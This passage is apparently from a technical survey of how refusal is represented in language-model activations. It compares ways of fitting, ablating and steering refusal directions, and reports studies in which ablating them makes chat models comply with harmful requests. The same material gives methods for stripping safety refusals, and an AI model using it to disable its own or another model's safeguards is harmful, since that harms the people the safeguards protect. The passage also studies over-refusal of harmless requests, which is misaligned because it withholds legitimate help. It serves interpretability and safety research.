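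The best filter can put weight on a coordinate that carries no information about the concept, because doing so cancels noise. Suppose the first number is a refusal signal $c$ plus some noise $n$, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers $c$ exactly, so the ideal filter is (1, −1). But changing $c$ changes only the first number, so the pattern is (1, 0). Ablating the pattern removes the signal completely. Ablating the filter turns $(c+n, n)$ into $(n+c/2, n+c/2)$, so each number then contains half the signal. In this case, the covariance-corrected direction (the filter) is worse to ablate than the pattern.

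Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) gives the filter an exact definition. It maximises

$$J(w) = \frac{(w \cdot \delta)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma\, w},$$

the squared distance between the class averages along $w$ divided by the variance within the classes. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) gives a short proof that $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is the solution. Substituting $u = \Sigma^{1/2}w$ and $q = \Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$ turns the ratio into $(u \cdot q)^2/\lVert u\rVert^2$, which is largest when $u$ is parallel to $q$. Then $w$ is parallel to $\Sigma^{-1/2}q = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

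Logistic regression instead minimises the average of $\log(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)})$, where $y$ is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and $b$ is a constant. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the solution with unlimited data points the same way as LDA's. But with a few hundred prompts and 4,096 dimensions, many directions separate the training prompts perfectly, and the fitted direction depends on how the researcher penalises large weights.

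Filters and patterns are convertible. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses a known formula in which the pattern for a filter $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,w$, where $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ is the covariance of all the activations together. For two classes of equal size, $\Sigma_{\text{tot}} = \Sigma + \tfrac14\delta\delta^{\top}$, so

$$\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \left(1 + \tfrac14\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta\right)\delta.$$

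The pattern for the LDA filter is therefore the difference in means. The filter and the pattern point the same way only if $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, meaning that multiplying by $\Sigma$ stretches $\delta$ without turning it. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows that their cosine is at least $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance along any direction. In the example with the style confound, the bound is 1/16 and the actual cosine is 0.55. The bound is very weak for real activations if a few coordinates vary far more than the rest.

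Whitening rescales the activations so that their within-class covariance $\Sigma$ becomes the identity matrix. This changes the difference in means from $\delta$ to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$. Converting that vector back to the original coordinates gives $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ if it is used to score activations, but $\delta$ if it is used to move them. "Whitened difference in means" can therefore refer to different vectors.

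Researchers disagree about which kind of direction to use for steering. *Shaping & Monitoring Models* favours the pattern for specifying a concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) had already found that classifier weights can predict a concept accurately while giving the wrong direction for it. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) steers reasoning with the LDA direction, on the grounds that it gives less weight to outlier dimensions with high variance.

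The difference in means is also easier to estimate. In 4,096 dimensions, a covariance matrix has more than 8 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 256 prompts can't be inverted without some further assumption. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) refitted each direction on five overlapping parts of the data and measured the cosine between the least similar pair. The median of these cosines was 0.82 for probe weights in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, but 0.99 for the difference in means in both models. These directions concerned success at reasoning tasks, not refusal, but a cosine of 0.82 between a base model's refusal probe and its chat model's could also come from refitting alone.

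Positive and negative examples that separate well along one direction may not separate well along another. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared three fitting methods on 36 datasets, each with 500 positive and 500 negative examples. Separation along the difference in means correlated strongly with separation along the logistic-regression direction, but not significantly with separation along the linear discriminant analysis (LDA) direction. When two classes overlap heavily, LDA can often find a direction with less overlap.

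### Detection, steering and ablation can disagree

An independent researcher tested how much this matters for behaviour and posted the results on the forum LessWrong in April 2026. The tests covered four model families and two features, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researcher fitted directions by difference in means and by logistic regression, then put each one to three uses:

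- **Detect:** does the direction distinguish examples with the behaviour from examples without it?
- **Steer:** does subtracting more of the direction steadily reduce the behaviour?
- **Silence:** does ablating the direction reduce the behaviour?

Detection and steering generally worked. The researcher reports an AUC of at least 0.91 for every direction on held-out data, but also lists 0.49, about chance, for the difference in means in Mistral 7B. Whether silencing worked depended on the model, the feature and the fitting method. The table's last column gives the cosine between the plain and the whitened difference in means.

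| Model and feature | Ablating the difference in means | Ablating the logistic-regression direction | Cosine after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | works | works | at least 0.92 |
| Gemma-2, refusal | refusal rises by 3 points | works | 0.54 |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | works | no effect | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | fails | fails at 3 of 4 checkpoints | 0.12 |

The researcher attributes this to confounds such as formality or sentence length. If a confound dominates the difference in means, ablation removes the confound and leaves most of the cause of the behaviour. The researcher used a simple form of whitening, which removes the single direction of greatest within-class variation and then refits the difference in means. In the worked example, this would remove the style axis and leave (1, 0), the driving axis. In Gemma-2, ablating the whitened direction lowered refusal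 by 17 points, whereas ablating the plain one had raised it by 3. In Llama-3, whitening slightly weakened the direction for refusal and made no difference for sycophancy.

The researcher then proposed keeping the plain direction if its cosine with the whitened one is at least 0.80, and using the whitened one otherwise. Across 22 tests, this rule found a working direction in all 17 cases where one existed, and ablation correctly showed no reliable effect in the other 5. The researcher chose the threshold on the same data, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be. Any threshold between 0.55 and 0.92 would have given the same choices, but the cosine for a new model could fall within that range. The results come from one author, who is least confident that the threshold would carry over to other features. The model could also compensate for the removal of a direction it uses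 (self-repair), which would hide the effect of ablation.

Ablating the difference in means can work in Gemma 2 models, so the failure reported on LessWrong does not hold for the whole family. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) ablated this direction in two Gemma 2 models, choosing the layer and position with Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure. A judge model's score for harmful compliance rose from 2.5% to 78.6% in the 2B version and from 0.3% to 79.1% in the 9B version. The LessWrong result comes from layer 18 alone, so a poor choice of layer could explain it just as well as a poor fitting method.

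### The case for the difference in means

Nora Belrose defended the difference in means on theoretical grounds in a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI. Suppose the model classifies requests by a linear score $\eta(x) = \beta \cdot x + \alpha$. The researcher doesn't know $\beta$, and the researcher's labels may not quite match the model's concept. Belrose assumes only that the score predicts those labels better than a constant guess would.

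This implies that $\beta \cdot \delta > 0$. If $\beta \cdot \delta$ were zero or negative, harmful requests would on average score no higher than harmless ones. For the usual convex losses, replacing every score with its class average can't increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase it either, because this doesn't lower the score of harmful requests or raise that of harmless ones. A constant would then predict the labels at least as well as the model's score, which contradicts the assumption.

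Adding a unit vector $u$ changes the score by $\beta \cdot u$. If $u$ points anywhere other than along $\delta$, some $\beta$ that meets the assumption makes this change negative, so the edit would push the model the wrong way. The difference in means is worst-case optimal in the sense that only the direction of $\delta$ avoids this for every such $\beta$.

In the worked example, the corrected direction (4, 0.5) is better if the model uses the first number. But a model with $\beta$ = (−1, 1) also fits the assumption, since $\beta \cdot \delta = 1$. Adding (4, 0.5) would lower that model's score by 3.5, while adding $\delta$ would raise it. The correction therefore relies on a guess about which differences affect the model's score. The difference in means avoids that guess, but has a weaker effect when the guess is right.

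Belrose proved this for addition but not for ablation. The proof assumes that the model reads the concept linearly, and it guarantees the sign of the change but not its size. The LessWrong results are consistent with the proof, since steering worked in every case and the failures came from ablation.

Ablating $\delta$ guarantees that the class averages coincide, so no linear classifier can predict the labels better than a constant guess. But the model can still refuse, and in the worked example it refuses 29% of requests of each kind.

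In a follow-up post, EleutherAI derives the smallest edit that erases this linear information when each example's label is known. With classes of equal size, the edit subtracts $\delta/2$ from every harmful activation and adds $\delta/2$ to every harmless one. Every activation in a class therefore shifts by the same amount, whereas directional ablation removes a different amount from each request. The harmful request at (1, 0) would move to (0.5, −1), so this edit wouldn't remove its refusal signal either. EleutherAI also warns that the edit can make the concept easier to extract by nonlinear methods, and a transformer's later layers are nonlinear.

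### Moving activations to a reference point

Even a well-fitted direction can give poor results, because ablation sets activations to zero along it and can overshoot the harmless average. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, therefore measure the component from a reference point, the average harmless activation $\nu$. Their edit is

$$x' = x - \hat r(\hat r^{\top}x) + \hat r(\hat r^{\top}\nu) + \alpha r.$$

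The second term removes the activation's own component along the direction, and the third replaces it with the harmless average. The last term adds a chosen amount of refusal. Marshall and colleagues derive the formula by requiring that, along the direction, $\alpha = 0$ gives the harmless average and $\alpha = 1$ gives the harmful one, so $r$ must be the difference in means at its full length.

In the earlier example with averages of (1, 1) for harmless and (3, 1) for harmful requests, ordinary ablation set the first number to 0. For every request, the affine edit sets it to 1 when $\alpha = 0$ and to 3 when $\alpha = 1$. Plain activation addition leaves a harmful request two units above a harmless one on average. A better reference point doesn't correct a confounded direction, however. In the example with the style confound, the harmless average is already (0, 0), so the affine edit with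 $\alpha = 0$ is the same as ablation, and the request at (1, 0) still keeps 0.8.

Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on ten models, applying it at one layer near the middle of each. In a recurrent model from the RWKV family, ordinary ablation produced nonsense, while the affine edit gave coherent text. The edit generally gave more consistent control of refusal than adding the vector, but not perfect control. Llama 3 8B responded almost alike to harmful and harmless prompts only at $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, slightly outside the intended range. They also tried LEACE, an erasure method that takes the covariance into account, but it didn't make the control more consistent and often made it worse. This preliminary result is evidence against assuming that covariance correction always helps.

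### Fitting a direction to the model's answers

Gradient fitting avoids some of these problems by optimising behaviour directly. Wollschläger and colleagues start with a random vector and adjust it to reduce three losses. With $f_{-r}$ for the model with $r$ ablated and $f_{+r}$ for the model with $r$ added, the total loss is

$$\begin{aligned} L(r) ={}& \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{-r}(\text{harmful}),\ \text{answer}\big) \\ &+ \lambda_2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{+r}(\text{harmless}),\ \text{refusal}\big) \\ &+ \lambda_3\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{-r}(\text{harmless}),\ f(\text{harmless})\big). \end{aligned}$$

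CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the target text. The first loss rewards answers to harmful requests after ablation, and the second rewards refusals of harmless requests after addition. The third penalises changes to ordinary answers under ablation. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each loss counts.

Wollschläger and colleagues compared the trained directions with differences in means from the same layers of seven chat models. The two were about equally effective under ablation, where harmful compliance averaged 71.9% for the trained direction and 72.1% for the difference in means. Under subtraction, the trained direction scored 69.9% and the difference in means 65.9%, even though the trained direction had not been optimized for subtraction. The trained direction's clearest advantage was its smaller side effects. Ablating it lowered TruthfulQA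 accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 5.6 for the difference in means.

Part of that gain comes from an explicit penalty for side effects. The standard method can only filter out candidates whose ablation changes harmless answers too much, which sometimes leaves few to choose from. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only one combination of layer and position gave a direction that met the limits on side effects and caused refusal when added.

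The choice of loss also matters. When the researchers trained a direction on Llama-3 8B with only the addition loss, ablating it made the model comply with harmful requests in 20% of cases. With moderate weight on both the addition and ablation losses, the rate was above 80%. A direction that is good at causing refusal can therefore be poor at removing it, even when an optimiser chose it by its effect on the model's answers.

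Wollschläger and colleagues used the difference-in-means direction to generate the target answers and refusals, so they trained their new vector partly to reproduce that direction's effects. They also used Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure to choose among vectors from the last steps of training. Their method is therefore not an independent check on the difference in means. The same optimisation can also find cones of directions that control refusal, so the direction from one run may not be the only one.

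*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder instead. The researchers select several refusal-related features and average their directions. They test whether the features are necessary by setting them to zero inside the autoencoder and feeding the reconstructed activation back into the model. This differs from ablating the averaged direction, because each feature can have a different strength on each prompt.

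### Choosing a direction without looking for refusals

Siu and colleagues designed COSMIC for models whose refusals don't follow a known template. It starts from the usual differences in means at the last five positions of each layer. The researchers then find the 10% of layers where the average harmful and harmless activations have the lowest cosine similarity. In those layers, they record the harmless average $\bar a$ and the harmful average $\bar b$. They also record $\bar a_+$, the harmless average with the candidate added, and $\bar b_-$, the harmful average with it ablated. The winning candidate maximises

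$$\cos(\bar a_+, \bar b) + \cos(\bar a, \bar b_-).$$

This rule requires no list of refusal words, but it still depends partly on the model's output, because the researchers also exclude candidates whose ablation changes the next-token probabilities too much on harmless prompts. The rule also can't separate refusal from a confound such as style. A vector that changes both will make harmless activations look more like harmful ones, so it can score better than a vector that changes refusal alone.

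To test the rule, Siu and colleagues used a system prompt that made models refuse everything. In one condition, they applied it only to the prompts for choosing among candidates. The rate of harmful answers after ablation or the affine edit stayed within 0.02 of normal, although phrase-matching would have had no contrast to use. Plain activation addition did less well, causing less refusal of harmless requests than normal in three of the six models, with the largest drop, 0.24, in Llama-3.1 70B. In another condition, they also applied the system prompt to the prompts for computing the candidates. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models then answered with unsafe content, as judged by a later version of Llama Guard. They removed the system prompt for these final tests.

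| Chat model | Ablation, normal fitting prompts | Ablation, all-refusal fitting prompts | Affine edit, normal fitting prompts | Affine edit, all-refusal fitting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
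| Gemma-2 27B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

With normal fitting prompts, ablation works better in both Qwen models and the affine edit works better in both Gemma models. The edits use different reference points, but Siu and colleagues also applied ablation at every layer and the affine edit at only one, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of moving activations to the harmless average.

When the model refused every prompt used to fit the direction, the direction was usually less effective, and sometimes nearly useless. Llama-3.1 8B was a puzzling exception, since ablating the direction fitted this way worked better than ablating the normal one. If a model refuses both the harmful and the harmless prompts, the difference between them may reflect harmful content more than the decision to refuse. Comparing a base model with its chat model raises a similar problem if the base model rarely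 refuses either set.

### How prompts change the fit

The token position also affects which concept a direction captures. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) takes the difference in means at a token in the instruction itself, instead of at the markers that follow it, and calls the result a harmfulness direction. Adding either this vector or the usual refusal direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, but the two had opposite effects on the model's behaviour in a separate prompting task. Two directions that both cause refusal may therefore not represent the same concept.

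Pairing prompts carefully helps with only some confounds. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case where each pair of examples differs by the same vector. The average difference then recovers that vector, while methods based on the direction of greatest variance often don't. But if every harmful prompt also differs from its partner in style, the recovered vector includes the style difference. Petrov (2026) tested one small model with ten prompts and reports, in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, that matching prompts by topic gave a direction with almost no effect.

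Researchers can also compare a base model with its aligned version on the same prompts. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) found that the main direction of change had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the aligned model's refusal direction, because most of the change was common to harmful and harmless prompts. Subtracting this shared change raised the cosine to 0.77 in Llama-3.1 8B, 0.86 in Gemma-2 9B and 0.50 in Qwen-2.5 7B.

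Individual words can also be confounds. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that harmfulness probes relied on trigger words and other surface patterns, which may explain why they did badly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed the most predictive words. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the probes usually scored benign prompts as more malicious than malicious ones, so reversing the scores would still have separated the two groups.

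### How scoring changes the fit

Every method that selects or trains a direction by its effect on refusal also depends on a definition of refusal. As a shortcut, Arditi and colleagues detect refusal from the first token of the answer. Siu and colleagues point out that "I" can open a helpful answer as well as a refusal, and that a refusal can begin with "Here's why". If such misclassifications are common for a model, the procedure can select a direction that changes the opening words more than it changes whether the model helps.

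Even an accurate probe can miss the direction with the strongest effect on answers. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which studies refusals to answer factual questions, compared probes fitted before and after the model's final rescaling of its activations. The two were equally accurate, but the direction fitted before rescaling had half the causal effect. The more effective direction mainly changed how the answer opened. Suppressing refusal didn't lead the model to produce correct answers that refusal had been blocking.

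A direction's score should also depend on whether the model's answers are coherent. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) transferred a refusal direction from Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention layers, to Mistral. Ablating it appeared to prevent refusal on 92.5% of harmful prompts, but only 3.0% of those answers passed a coherence check. A selection rule that counted every non-refusal as a success would have rated this direction highly.

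The choice between two reasonable judges can matter much less. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measured how much replacing particular words reduced refusal in five Qwen3.5 models. It scored the answers with a judge for explicit refusals and with GuardReasoner-8B, a separate safety model. The two judges' estimates of this reduction differed by at most 0.023 in any model.

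## Whether refusal uses one direction or several

The claim that a single direction controls refusal can mean three things:

- One direction is enough. Removing it mostly stops refusal, and adding it causes refusal.
- It is the only direction with these effects.
- All refusals share one representation, whatever the model is refusing and why.

Later studies support the first claim for refusals that come from safety training. They contradict the second, and the third holds only in part.

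### One direction is enough for safety refusals

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, turn the first claim into a measurement. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Let $S(k)$ be the share of answers that change as intended, and stay coherent, when the researchers add or ablate $k$ directions together. A behaviour that $t$ directions control reliably has steering dimensionality $t$ if

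$$S(k+1) \ge S(k)\ \text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t)\ \text{ for } k \ge t,$$

for both addition and ablation. Control improves up to $t$ directions and then levels off.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with one, two, three and five directions. They computed the difference in activations for each of 200 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then extracted directions from these differences in three ways. Clustering the differences into $k$ groups and averaging each group gives $k$ directions, and with one group this is the ordinary difference in means. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that account for most of the differences. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average difference, so it captures how the pairs vary around that average.

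For refusals of harmful requests, one direction worked about as well as several in both models. Clustering, SVD and PCA all gave effective directions in Qwen, but only clustering and SVD did in Llama. PCA's failure there isn't surprising, because it starts by removing the average difference. Its success in Qwen is better evidence than SVD's that different directions can each work, because the first SVD direction often lies close to the difference in means.

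A refusal direction can also control refusals of messages unlike any used to fit it. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) studied chat models' responses to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, where refusing to engage can itself do harm. The researchers fitted a direction on general harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm. Their test sets deliberately included every disclosure that the model had refused. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the direction cut the refusal rate from 30–39% to at most 0.7%, while ablating a random direction left it at 29–35%. In Phi-4-mini, explicit refusals almost disappeared, but 10–19% of answers still avoided the disclosure, for example by only referring the person elsewhere. Although refusals fell, the share of answers with at least one problem on the researchers' safety rubric rose in five of six comparisons.

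### Several directions can do the same job

Goel and colleagues also found that refusal can change with little contribution from the fitted direction. Adding a clinician-written protocol to the prompt made both models refuse less and moved their activations along the refusal direction. In Phi-4-mini, reversing that movement restored some refusals, raising the refusal rate from 1.7% to 10.5% on one dataset. In Llama it restored none, so the protocol must also have reduced refusal in some other way.

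Wollschläger and colleagues looked for other directions systematically, by extending their gradient fitting from one vector to a region. A concept cone is the set of all combinations of $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_i$ with non-negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The definition excludes negative weights because reversing a refusal direction would weaken refusal. Every direction in the cone should pass both the addition and the ablation test, so each training step computes the loss on randomly sampled directions inside the cone as well as on its edges, the vectors $b_i$.

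The researchers found such cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating each one. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened sooner in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell sharply beyond four dimensions. Larger models may have more room for perpendicular directions that affect refusal, since the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14B Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5B one.

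The cones show that the direction isn't unique, but they don't establish that refusal has several causes, because perpendicular directions can act on the same signal. Suppose refusal depends on one signal along a unit vector $u$. Ablating $b_i$ removes a fraction $(b_i \cdot u)^2$ of it, and for perpendicular unit vectors these fractions add up to at most 1. In a two-dimensional cone, each edge could remove half the signal, which may be enough to bring it below the threshold for refusal. In a five-dimensional cone, at least one edge removes no more than a fifth. A single signal can explain small cones fairly easily, but larger ones suggest that there are several signals or that ablation also disrupts refusal less directly. If there is only one signal, the edges should also be the least effective directions in the cone, and the researchers found that they tend to degrade first.

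Another experiment suggests that directions in the same cone have somewhat different effects. For each harmful prompt, the researchers tried several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one. This worked better than randomly sampling the same number of answers with one direction ablated, but only when the number of attempts was small.

### Perpendicular directions are not always independent

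If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, ablating $v$ leaves the component along $r$ unchanged:

$$r^{\top}(x - v\,v^{\top}x) = r^{\top}x \quad\text{if } r^{\top}v = 0 \text{ and } \lVert v\rVert = 1.$$

But this holds only for the activation being edited. Later layers compute new values from it and can carry information from one direction to the other. Suppose an activation starts as (1, 0) and a later layer adds the first number to the second, giving (1, 1). The two axes are perpendicular, yet ablating the first axis before that layer leaves the second number at 0 instead of 1.

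Wollschläger and colleagues saw this in real models. They trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference in means, then ablated each direction in turn. Ablating either one reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer $l$ in the set,

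$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu),$$

where $x_{-\mu}$ is the activation when the researchers ablate $\mu$ throughout the model. In other words, removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the other shows up, even after all the later computation.

The researchers added a penalty to the training loss for violations of independence, and found several refusal directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of one another. Each new direction was less effective than the last, but still much more effective than a random one. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together lowered refusal further, and ablating four or more lowered it more than ablating the difference in means did. By contrast, ablating several differences in means from different layers worked no better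 than ablating one.

This is the best evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, but it has limits. The penalty covers only the last token of harmful prompts, so the directions could interact elsewhere. The researchers also trained every direction towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms. Since the difference in means outperforms any one of these directions in Gemma 2 2B, the mechanisms may not be equally important.

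Steering dimensionality is the number of directions needed at once, so it can be one even when many different directions are effective. A cone shows how many such alternatives there are.

### Refusals for different reasons

Models also refuse requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack or that treat them as human. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 categories of refusal, drawn from four datasets. For each category, the researchers computed the difference in means between 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones.

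In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between the refusal directions for two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The directions for five safety-related categories, including hate speech and help with crimes, were fairly close, with cosines of 0.73 to 0.92. Refitting a direction on new samples from the same category gave cosines of about 0.97 to 0.99. Some of these are probably too high, because two samples of 32 prompts from a pool of about 50 must overlap. But the larger pools gave similar values, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between categories.

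The directions nevertheless had similar effects when added. At high enough strength, each one made Gemma refuse nearly all prompts, both harmful and benign. Their similarity at that strength isn't very informative, because refusal rates can't go much higher. The table gives the share of benign prompts refused at lower strengths for five of the directions. The share of harmful prompts refused was already between 0.92 and 1.00 in every case.

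| Direction fitted on | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| XSTest, a test of over-refusal | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Help with crimes | 0.22 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.29 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

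The curves have a similar shape, but the safety-related directions reach the ceiling sooner. The results for Llama 3 8B are better evidence of a shared trade-off, because they include strengths well below the ceiling. At a strength of 1, each of the 11 directions raised refusal of benign prompts from 0.26 to between 0.30 and 0.34, and refusal of harmful prompts from 0.44 to between 0.46 and 0.60.

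The wording of the refusals differed more. When the researchers added the direction for requests that treat the model as human, all of Gemma's refusals cited the model's own limits. Adding the direction for help with crimes produced refusals on safety or ethical grounds 88% of the time. The difference was smaller in the other two models, where the direction for treating the model as human also produced mostly safety refusals.

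However, ablating one safety direction from Gemma stopped every refusal in the test sets for hate speech, crimes and inappropriate topics. For requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported, or that treated the model as human, 34–45% of refusals remained. More than half of these other refusals thus depended on something they share with safety refusals.

Ablating any one of the 11 category directions in Gemma prevented at most 14% of refusals on a pool of prompts drawn from all the categories. Directions fitted on mixed prompts did better, and the researchers take this as a sign that no single category captures the shared core. But a direction fitted only on WildGuardMix, one of the four datasets, prevented 76%, while the category direction from the same dataset prevented 2%. The choice of prompts evidently mattered a great deal, so category alone can't explain the poor results.

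The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to look for features common to all the categories. They listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal in each of the 11 categories, and nearly 900 features appeared on every list. This suggests a large shared core, but the lists may be too long to establish it. Few features are active on any one prompt, so the end of every list could be filled with features that barely differ between refused and answered prompts.

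Mistaken refusals of harmless requests also test whether all refusals share a representation. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as translating a sentence that mentions something dangerous. The direction for mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests. Ablating the harmful-request direction lowered correct refusals from 65% to 20% and mistaken ones from 55% to 25%. Maskey and colleagues conclude that a single direction fails to control mistaken refusals, because ablating it removes more of the correct ones. But the ablation also removed over half of the mistaken refusals, so the two kinds overlap substantially. Nearly all the mistaken refusals came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis, so they are weak evidence for the claim that each task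 has its own direction.

Refusal on instruction is the clearest exception to a shared representation. Wang and colleagues told their two models to refuse every request, including harmless ones. Ablating the safety directions did little to stop these refusals. They then fitted new directions by comparing refusals with helpful answers to the same harmless questions, but even five of these did not give reliable control. Ablating them had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent.

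This doesn't mean that refusal on instruction needs six or more directions. The researchers measured activations at the end of complete answers, which may be a poor place to find what causes a model to start refusing. They also ablated only in the middle third of the layers, and the instruction stayed in the prompt, where later layers could read it again. Following an instruction to refuse may work like following any other instruction, with no dedicated direction.

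These results may be compatible if several signals feed into one main refusal direction. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports this arrangement in Llama 3 8B after safety fine-tuning. A dominant direction governed refusal. Smaller perpendicular directions represented features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories, and they strengthened or weakened the dominant one.

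### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model could also recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tests whether harmfulness and refusal have different representations. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, it compares two token positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the fixed markers that follow it. Without these markers, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96% to 59%.

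On ordinary prompts, harm and refusal go together, so the researchers turned to the model's mistakes: harmful instructions that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. For each activation $h$, they computed

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation of correctly handled instructions at the same position. A positive score means that the activation is closer to the refused harmful group. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful instructions mostly scored positive and refused harmless ones negative, so activations there grouped by harmfulness. At the last marker the pattern reversed, and they grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in later layers.

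The harmfulness direction is the difference in means at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction here instead compares refused with accepted instructions, at the last marker. The cosine between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet Llama 3 refused 94% of harmless requests when the harmfulness direction was added and 100% when the refusal direction was added, each at its best layer. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

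To separate their effects, the researchers followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A vector that makes a request seem more harmful should push the model towards "Certainly", while one that only promotes refusal should leave it at "No".

| Vector added | Harmless request on its own | Harmless request followed by the question |
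|---|---|---|
| None | usually answers | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction | refuses more often | shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction | refuses more often | stays at "No" |

Subtracting the vectors from harmful requests gave matching results. The harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", and the refusal direction did not.

The harmfulness direction leads to a refusal in one task and "Certainly" in the other, so a general push towards negative or positive words can't explain its effect. Such a push could explain the effect of the refusal direction, which favours a negative reply in both tasks. This fits the researchers' view that the refusal direction mostly carries surface signals of refusal. The low cosine similarity between the two directions is weaker evidence that they are separate than the behavioural test, because they come from different token positions as well as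 different comparisons.

Later studies find the same separation in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. *HARC* (2026) finds that the cosine depends on the layer, and that the two directions are furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

### What a harmful-against-harmless fit picks up

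The usual refusal direction compares harmful with harmless prompts, not refused with accepted ones. Suppose, as a simplification, that harmful requests add a vector $h$ to the activation and that an upcoming refusal adds another vector $r$. If the model refuses a share $p$ of the harmful fitting prompts and a share $q$ of the harmless ones, the difference in means is

$$\delta = h + (p - q)\,r.$$

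In a chat model that refuses nearly all harmful requests and few harmless ones, $\delta$ contains almost all of $r$. If a model refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often, $r$ drops out of $\delta$ and only harmfulness is left. This may explain Siu and colleagues' results with the all-refusal system prompt.

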